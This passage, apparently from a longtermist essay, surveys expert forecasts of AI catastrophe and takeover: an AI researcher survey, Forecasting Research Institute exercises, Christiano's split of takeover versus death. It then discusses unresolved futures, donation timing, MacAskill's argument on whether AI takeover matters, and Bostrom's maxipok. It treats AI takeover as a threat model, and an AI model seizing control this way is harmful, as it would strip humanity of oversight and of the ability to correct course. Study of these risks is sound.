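Respondents also divided 100 per cent probability among five kinds of long-run impact, supposing that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median was 10 per cent for "extremely good" and 5 per cent for "extremely bad", which suggests that a typical respondent put most of the probability on the three categories between them. Those categories grade how good the impact is, so probability placed there is not a forecast that the outcome will stay unresolved. A mediocre world frozen by treaty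 would belong there as much as one that was still changing.

### Outcomes short of extinction, and longer horizons

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has asked about a wider range of outcomes. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an eight-week exercise held in spring 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI, all experts in the field, and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. By the end, the median worried participant gave AI a 20 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the median sceptic gave it 0.12 per cent.

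For this question, a catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion. This definition is unusually clear about permanence, but it leaves out takeovers that many people survive. One worried participant lowered their probability of catastrophe without becoming more hopeful about human control. They had given more weight to the possibility that an AI takes over without soon killing everyone, which they tentatively put at 10 per cent.

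Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about 11 mutually exclusive outcomes for 2100. The sceptics gave their highest median, 25.5 per cent, to a world that uses powerful AI and whose people rate their lives between 4 and 8 out of 10. The median country scored about 5.7 at the time, so such lives could be much like today's. They gave another 20.4 per cent to powerful AI that exists but isn't widely used. The worried group gave these two outcomes 10 and 4 per cent, and gave 38 per cent to a world where people rate their lives above 8. The worried group gave a median of 5 per cent to a disaster that at least halves the population without causing extinction, and the sceptics gave it 1 per cent.

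None of these categories specifies how long the condition would last. People in 2100 could rate their lives at 9 under a constitution that AI will enforce forever, or under a treaty that expires in 2101. Sceptics raised possibilities in their written reasons and follow-up calls that bear more directly on whether the future stays open, such as AI causing a collapse from which humanity recovers, or humans and AI merging so gradually that no category fits.

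Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or push the typical rating of life below 4 in the next thousand years, and they split that chance by period.

- The worried group put 35 per cent on this happening before 2100, 3 per cent on the following century and 1 per cent on the period from 2200 to 3023.
- The sceptics put 7.6 per cent, 12 per cent and 20 per cent on the same periods.
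- The chance of avoiding all of it was 60 per cent for the worried group and 70 per cent for the sceptics.

If the world reaches 2100 without any of these outcomes, the worried group's medians imply about a 6 per cent chance of one in the following nine centuries, or 4/(4 + 60). The sceptics' medians imply 31 per cent, or 32/(32 + 70). These figures are rough because medians need not add up to 100 per cent. The worried group's answers still look much like the either-way premise, with nearly all the danger before 2100, while the sceptics expect the danger to continue.

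But much of the openness the sceptics expect could come during a very slow AI transition rather than after it. Their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force deciding what happens was 2450, compared with 2045 for the worried group. Some of the bad outcomes would also be reversible; a halved population, for example, can grow back.

### The newer expert panel

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts from May and June 2026 of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 10 per cent if AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030, and at 2 per cent if AI is only a capable assistant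 in 2030.

Humanity would survive many disasters of that size, but the question also covers extinction, and panellists did not separate the two. The 10 per cent is therefore an upper limit on the chance of a very large AI disaster that humanity survives. Smaller disasters look much more likely, with the median expert giving a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Such an event could easily have no lasting effect.

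Experts also saw roughly a 25 per cent chance that, with rapid AI progress, two of the eight largest democratic economies would become authoritarian by 2040. This is about as close as the panel came to asking about political lock-in, but a government that is authoritarian in 2040 could still fall later.

In an earlier survey wave, reported in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts gave a 24 per cent chance that AI would be as important as farming by 2040, and an 11 per cent chance that it would be as important as the rise of humans. But a huge change need not settle the long-run future. Farming transformed nearly every society, and people kept changing their governments and beliefs for thousands of years afterwards.

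### Estimates by named researchers

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, published separate figures in 2023 for several things that people call doom. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* sets them out:

- He put AI takeover at 22 per cent: 15 from systems that humans build and 7 from smarter systems that those systems build.
- He put the chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI at 20 per cent. Takeover accounted for 11 points of this, and other causes, such as a more destructive war, for 9.
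- He put the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within those ten years at 46 per cent. This consists of the 22 for takeover, the 9 for deaths from other causes, and 15 for other mistakes, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments.

These figures show that a single "probability of doom" can combine very different outcomes. In half of Christiano's takeover cases, most people are still alive after ten years. More than half of the probability of irreversible damage comes from something other than takeover. He counts the 9 points for war and similar causes first as the death of most humans and then as extinction. If 80 million people survived, Rodriguez would expect them to rebuild, so some of the 46 per cent may be for disasters that humanity would survive.

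The other 54 per cent isn't all success either. A commenter on the same page imagines a future that is neither good nor irreversibly ruined, in which an immortal dictator uses AI to stay in power and rules terribly for a thousand years before humanity gets another chance.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, from September 2026, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 per cent. It also reports that Geoffrey Hinton put the chance of extinction caused by AI at 10 to 20 per cent, and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly". Hubinger's figure doesn't cover later decades or a takeover that leaves people alive. Amodei's phrase could include a disaster from which everyone eventually recovers.

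Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, wrote that he expects "we will permanently lose control of" superintelligence if people build it without more robust alignment. Axios does not report how likely he thinks people are to build it that way.

Estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI vary widely. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance at 99 per cent, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks it is effectively zero.

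### Why one minus doom isn't success

If someone puts doom at 10 per cent, the other 90 per cent includes good and lasting futures, but also disasters that humanity survives, muddling through, lasting but mediocre arrangements, and worlds where the AI transition has not happened by the date in the question. Their probability of a good and lasting future may therefore be lower than 90 per cent.

Suppose two people both put a permanently bad outcome at 10 per cent, so they would give the same answer to a survey question about doom alone. The first puts a settled success at 80 per cent and an unresolved outcome at 10 per cent, while the second reverses those two figures. With the values from the earlier three-outcome example, the transition settles 71 per cent of the long-run variance on the first view and 17 per cent on the second.

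The table sorts the main estimates by what they cover. A blank means that nobody asked for, or gave, a figure of that kind.

| Estimate | Permanently bad | Survived disaster | Unresolved | Settled and good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill for Forethought, by 2100 | | | at least 33%, by inference | |
| AI researchers, Grace and colleagues | 5–10% | | | |
| Worried group, Rosenberg and colleagues, by 2100 | 20% | 5% | | |
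| Sceptics, Rosenberg and colleagues, by 2100 | 0.12% | 1% | | |
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute, by 2100 with rapid progress | | at most 10% | | |
| Christiano, 2023 | 46% | | | |
| Hubinger, 2026, within a decade | over 10% | | | |

The last column is empty, and the only entry under "unresolved" is an inference from one philosopher's remark. Defenders of the either-way premise can cite the AI researchers' 5 to 10 per cent as support only if they also show that most of the other 90 per cent or more would be *settled*. The figure isn't evidence that the future will stay open, either.

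### How far to trust the numbers

Researchers' forecasts about AI can depend on how the question is worded. In AI Impacts' survey, those asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment through loss of control of AI gave a higher median probability than those asked about AI causing these outcomes in any way. This is inconsistent, because loss of control is only one of the ways and can't be more likely than all of them together. Their forecasts of automation were even less consistent. Grace and colleagues report that researchers gave an even chance of machines outperforming humans at every *task* by 2047, but the date for every *occupation* was 2116.

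The newer panel had a related problem with wording. Its experts had forecast what share of the panel would later say that AI had progressed rapidly, but the institute's report presented the answer as the probability of rapid progress. The institute restored the original wording after critics objected, according to a comment on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025). "Unresolved" is a much less familiar idea than "occupation", so answers about it would probably depend even more on the phrasing.

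Very small probabilities are hard to estimate. One sceptic in the 2023 exercise reported "endlessly arguing with myself over the appropriate number of zeroes" and ended up with a figure a hundred times higher than their first. Another worked through a series of smaller questions and got about a hundredth of their direct estimate. AI Impacts discusses a similar worry, that people who answer 5 per cent may really mean a tiny probability. This uncertainty matters a great deal for deciding how much to spend on preventing extinction. It matters much less for this section, which is about what the remaining probability consists of, because more than 99 per cent remains whether a sceptic's figure is 0.1 or 0.001 per cent.

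About 15 per cent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part in 2023. Worried researchers may have been more likely to respond, but respondents who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median of 5 per cent. More seriously, publishing papers on machine learning doesn't teach researchers how long a world government would last. In the 2023 exercise, the institute chose the two groups because they disagreed, so an average of their answers would mean very little.

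**Track record.** Forecasters can check their short-term predictions, sometimes sooner than they expect. In spring 2026, panellists predicted how long a software task AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

Many of the questions from the 2023 exercise will have answers by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* leaves open how much anyone should then trust the more accurate group's forecasts about 2100. No one has a track record of forecasting the next million years, and accurate forecasts of what software can do are weak evidence of good judgement about whether power and values will stop changing.

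Researchers could at least survey forecasters on the missing question: if AI does most of the world's work by 2100, how likely is it that a well-informed observer would still be very unsure how good the next million years will be? Nobody alive could score the answers, but the same people could also forecast earlier signs that the future was being settled, such as an AI-enforced treaty with no expiry date, or one government controlling most of the world's computing power by 2050.

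## What unresolved outcomes mean for the claim that this century is pivotal

People who call this century pivotal could mean at least three things:

- The AI transition will settle nearly everything about the long-run future.
- It will settle more than any other period.
- It gives people the best chance anyone will have to do good with a given amount of effort.

The either-way premise is the claim that the transition settles nearly everything. Someone could reject it and still think the transition settles more than any other period does, or that nobody will ever have better opportunities to do good.

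### If half or more stays open

If half of the long-run variance remains after the transition, the claim that the transition settles nearly everything is false. The claim looks doubtful even if unresolved outcomes are unlikely. In the earlier example, a one-in-ten chance of an unresolved outcome lowered the share of variance settled to 85 per cent.

The claim that the transition settles more than any other period can be true even if the transition leaves much more unresolved. Today's expected shares of the variance settled by each successive period can't add up to more than 100 per cent, so if the transition is expected to settle half, no later period can be expected to settle more.

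If this century settles less than half of the variance in long-run outcomes, whether it is the pivotal one depends on how quickly the rest is settled. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill expects this century to settle about a third. Suppose he is right, and that each year from 2100 there is a fixed chance that something settles whatever is left. At 0.1 per cent a year, the next century would settle only about 6 per cent of today's variance, far less than this one. At 2 per cent a year, it would settle 58 per cent and have a stronger claim to be pivotal. The two centuries would settle equal shares at about 0.7 per cent a year.

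This is awkward for anyone who defends the either-way premise by saying that unresolved worlds soon settle. The faster they settle, the more likely the next century matters more than this one. Parfit avoided the problem by talking about "the next few centuries". This century and the next two would together settle 99 per cent of the variance at a settling rate of 2 per cent a year, and 45 per cent at a rate of 0.1 per cent.

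The ranking also depends on when one makes it. In the earlier model of repeated transitions, the first transition settles 52 per cent of the variance as seen from today, and the second settles only 21 per cent because it may never happen. But if the second did happen, the people living through it would face the same odds and stakes, and it would settle 52 per cent of the variance that remained. They would then have as much reason to call their own time the hinge of history as people do now.

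### Deciding a lot and being easy to influence

A period can decide a great deal without giving anyone an unusual chance to do good. MacAskill's concept of influentialness comes from a model by the economist Philip Trammell, in which the good a donor does depends on how much they spend, how quickly extra spending stops helping, and how good the opportunities are at that time. Influentialness is the quality of those opportunities, and it differs between people as well as periods. MacAskill's example is a farmer in the Central African Republic, who may live at the most influential time in history but has no access to its opportunities.

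Suppose that a contest between two AI systems will decide whether the future is worth 0 or 1, and that a billion dollars of safety work would improve the odds by a hundredth of a percentage point. That work adds 0.0001 to the expected value of the future. Suppose also that governments are drafting a space treaty that lapses after 50 years, and that a billion dollars of legal work would raise the chance of a good text by two percentage points. There is a one-in-ten chance that somebody makes the treaty permanent before it lapses; otherwise it will have no lasting effects. If a good permanent treaty is worth 0.5 more than a bad one, the legal work adds 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.001. This is ten times as much as the safety work adds, even though far more value depends on the contest.

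The safety work would do more good if the numbers were different. So people now could have the best opportunities even if most of the variance remains after the transition, and they could lack them even if none remains.

Unresolved outcomes also weaken the claim in a different way, because they leave room for later people to rival people now in influence. MacAskill's argument that wiser successors could do more good works only if they still have something to decide, and this is more likely the more likely an unresolved outcome is. But later people may have less influence because a civilisation spread across many star systems would be much harder for one group to affect.

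In practice, the relevant comparison is between people today and those who could inherit their resources. MacAskill considers a narrower version of the hinge hypothesis, limited to the next thousand years, because nobody can count on passing money on for much longer. Mogensen adds that comparisons with past people matter here only as evidence about future ones. The narrower version is easier to believe, but MacAskill still thinks it unlikely that people today have better opportunities than everyone in the coming centuries.

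### Acting now or saving for later

The usual case for saving is that money grows. MacAskill calculates that a fund earning a real return of 5 per cent a year would be 17,000 times as large after 200 years. But the world economy would grow too, and if the fund grew one percentage point faster than the economy, its share of world wealth would be only seven times as large. The amount matters most for buying vaccines, but the share probably matters more for influencing who controls AI or space, because competitors will be richer as well.

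None of this growth helps if the transition settles the future before anyone spends the money. The risk of a permanent bad outcome is therefore a strong reason to spend while spending can still prevent it. Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, builds a giving plan on the assumption that money stops mattering after the "singularity", the point at which AI transforms everything. The aim is to give an equal amount every year until then, which is difficult because nobody knows the date.

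In the discussion *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, Caleb Maresca doubts that the outcomes are binary. AI might take over nearly all human work while leaving property rights in place. In that unresolved world, capital saved beforehand would be more valuable than ever, and billions of people without jobs or savings might need help.

A rough rule combines these considerations. Let *u* be the chance that the future is still open when the savings are due to be spent, and *k* the chance that the savings survive in usable form if it is. Let *R* be the factor by which they have grown, and *i* the good that a unit of resources can then do, relative to now. If money does no long-run good once the future is settled, saving is better than spending when

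u × k × R × i > 1.

The table gives the value of *i* at which the two are equally good.

| Chance the future is still open | Chance the savings survive | Growth | Good per unit needed later, relative to now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 10-fold | 4 |
| 50% | 50% | 10-fold | 0.4 |
| 50% | 5% | 10-fold | 4 |
| 50% | 50% | none | 4 |
| 5% | 50% | 100-fold | 0.4 |

Raising the chance of an unresolved world from 5 to 50 per cent makes saving ten times as attractive. Very high returns, which some people expect, could do the same even if the future would probably be settled. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss returns of 10 to 100 times for donors who take transformative AI seriously. They consider the case for spending most philanthropic money during the intelligence explosion (the burst of progress they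 expect once AI does most research) rather than before it. Donors could then hire AI researchers by the million instead of struggling to recruit people. Saving until then assumes only that the important decisions will still be open partway through the transition, not that they will still be open at the end.

### Savings that the transition could destroy

The most serious objection to saving is that *k* may be tiny. After an AI takeover, savings are worth only what the AI chooses to honour, and after a collapse they are worth nothing. After a great success, the world may be so rich that extra money hardly helps. That leaves worlds between these extremes where courts still work. Even there, a government facing mass unemployment might tax or seize shares in AI companies, the assets that would have grown most. Many other donors will also have made fortunes from AI by then, so each fund may be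 a small part of the total.

The people in charge of a fund might also change their minds about what it is for. Forethought mentions that a donor could guard against this by irrevocably giving the money to an independent foundation bound by a constitution. But the donor's successors might have good reasons to change the fund's purpose, and the foundation would prevent them from doing so.

MacAskill's example of why knowledge matters also shows how much survival matters. In it, someone who has a 60 per cent chance of using resources well should pass them to a successor who has an 80 per cent chance. That is right if the successor is sure to receive them. But if the resources don't grow, and there is less than a 75 per cent chance that they arrive in usable form, it is better to spend them now.

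I think this objection defeats any plan to put nearly everything into shares and wait, but it is much weaker against preserving other things. Paper libraries and seed stores would be useful after a collapse, when shares would not. People who know how to inspect AI systems, and institutions that can act on what they find, would be useful in a world of many powers and partly reliable AI. Most of these have to exist before the transition, so preparing for an unresolved world often means spending money now.

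It is unclear whether such spending counts as acting now or as saving. MacAskill counts time spent increasing the number of impartial altruists as investment. Mogensen asks whether spending *money* on this would also count, and whether giving existing altruists more influence would. If investment means any use of resources for the sake of the distant future, longtermists are always investing and have no decision to make about timing. For the AI transition, it is more useful to ask in which outcomes the spending would help. Work on preventing takeover is valuable mainly if takeover would be permanent, while a seed store helps only if people survive to use it.

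### MacAskill's consistency argument

Much of the case for acting before the transition concerns AI takeover. MacAskill argues in his Forethought essay that some longtermists have no good reason to treat takeover as a long-run priority. These are people who think a future with a civilisation is better than an empty one, but that nobody can predict which civilisations would be better than others. They have a long-run reason to prevent extinction but not takeover, because a ruling AI would probably build a civilisation too, and they have no view about whether it would be better or worse than a human one. They still have an ordinary reason to prevent takeover, which is that it might kill everyone alive.

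The natural answer, that the AI's civilisation would be worse, is a judgement about the quality of a distant civilisation. MacAskill sees no strong reason to make that judgement but refuse to judge whether the future would be better with the United States or China as global hegemon.

One reply is that human futures have much more in common with each other than with AI futures. MacAskill answers that human futures still differ enormously in value. This only partly answers the reply, because those differences may be impossible to predict. The future under either hegemon might be anything from dreadful to wonderful, with the same expected value as far as anyone can tell. A person can therefore, without contradiction, predict a large difference in value between human and AI futures while being unable to predict the difference between futures led by two groups of humans.

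They still need some evidence for the large difference, and Davidson's comparison of AI and human takeovers shows that it isn't obvious. The best reply relies on a judgement these sceptics already accept, that a future with a civilisation is better than an empty one. A ruling AI might not be sentient and might never create anyone who was. Nobody in its civilisation would then have a life that could go well or badly, and on many moral views that civilisation would be worth no more than empty space. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of this, and that AI civilisations would otherwise be as good on average as human ones. Preventing takeover would then be worth 30 per cent as much as preventing an extinction that left space permanently empty.

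This gives sceptics a long-run reason to prevent takeover, though a weaker one than many of them have in mind. The reason wouldn't apply to an AI that was sure to fill the galaxy with happy beings. Anyone who wants a stronger reason has to claim some ability to predict how good different civilisations would be. They should then also care about which humans hold power and what rights artificial minds have, both of which people in an unresolved world could still change.

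### Bostrom's rule of thumb

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) advises people who want to benefit humanity as a whole to maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", one without existential catastrophe. He calls this principle maxipok and considers it a rule of thumb at best. It differs from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Bostrom notes that, since nobody can completely rule out extinction, maximin would imply that everyone should start partying as if there were no tomorrow.

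Bostrom counts more than extinction as an existential catastrophe. Humanity might survive but never reach technological maturity, which is roughly the most advanced technology that is feasible. It might reach maturity in a hopelessly flawed way, or with good prospects that it later ruins. A world that muddles through the AI transition could still end in any of these ways, so it is not yet an OK outcome.

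Let *g* be the chance that the transition leads to a lasting good outcome, and *h* the chance that an unresolved world avoids existential catastrophe in the end. If *u* is now the chance that the transition ends unresolved, the chance of an OK outcome is

g + u × h.

If *g* is 30 per cent and *u* and *h* are both 50 per cent, this comes to 55 per cent. Raising *h* to 60 per cent would add five percentage points, as would shifting five percentage points of probability from permanent disaster to lasting success. So even someone who follows maxipok strictly may do as much good by improving the prospects of an unresolved world as by trying to secure lasting success during the transition.

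Maxipok treats all OK outcomes alike, which is reasonable if they are about equally good. Bostrom, replying to Beckstead, wrote that his own concept is most useful when likely scenarios fall "relatively sharply into two distinct categories". Forethought rejects the assumption that they do, which is called Dichotomy.

Forethought divides the effect of an action into two parts. If *P* is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and *K* is the expected value of the future without one, the change in expected value is

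(P_new − P_old) × K_old + P_new × (K_new − K_old).

The first part is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from making the other futures better. In Forethought's example, forming a strong world government would remove a 1 per cent risk of extinction from bioweapons, but its authoritarian rule would permanently make the future 5 per cent less valuable. If *K* starts at 1, the first part is +0.01 and the second is −0.05. Someone following maxipok would form the government and lose 0.04 in expected value.

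Forethought considers three defences of Dichotomy. The first is that any fairly good civilisation will eventually work out what is best and do it. But an immortal dictator could avoid hearing arguments that might change his mind. The second is that there is a low limit on how good things can be. Forethought replies that there is no matching limit on how bad they can be, and that futures full of suffering could vary greatly in value. The third is that the best use of resources may be thousands of times better than nearly any other, which would make any future without it almost worthless by comparison. But different groups might divide up space. If a fifth of it went to people who used it in the best way, the future would have about a fifth of its potential value.

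One commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of Forethought's argument, points out that a rule of thumb can't be false, only more or less useful than other rules. Maxipok might still be a good guide if *most* ways of locking in a flawed future would destroy over 90 per cent of the future's value, since they would then count as existential catastrophes themselves. Another commenter argues that if a vast number of groups shared outer space, their successes and failures would average out, and most futures in which humanity survived would be about equally good. That would support Dichotomy, but the argument assumes that the groups' values are largely independent, and a few powerful countries or companies might shape all of them before anyone left the solar system.

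Maxipok is also easier to coordinate around. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but agreeing on which values to make permanent would be much harder. Some of Forethought's proposals avoid this problem because they only postpone the choice. Governments could write treaties that lapse unless the parties renew them, or temporarily ban claims on resources in space, without first agreeing on what the future should be like.
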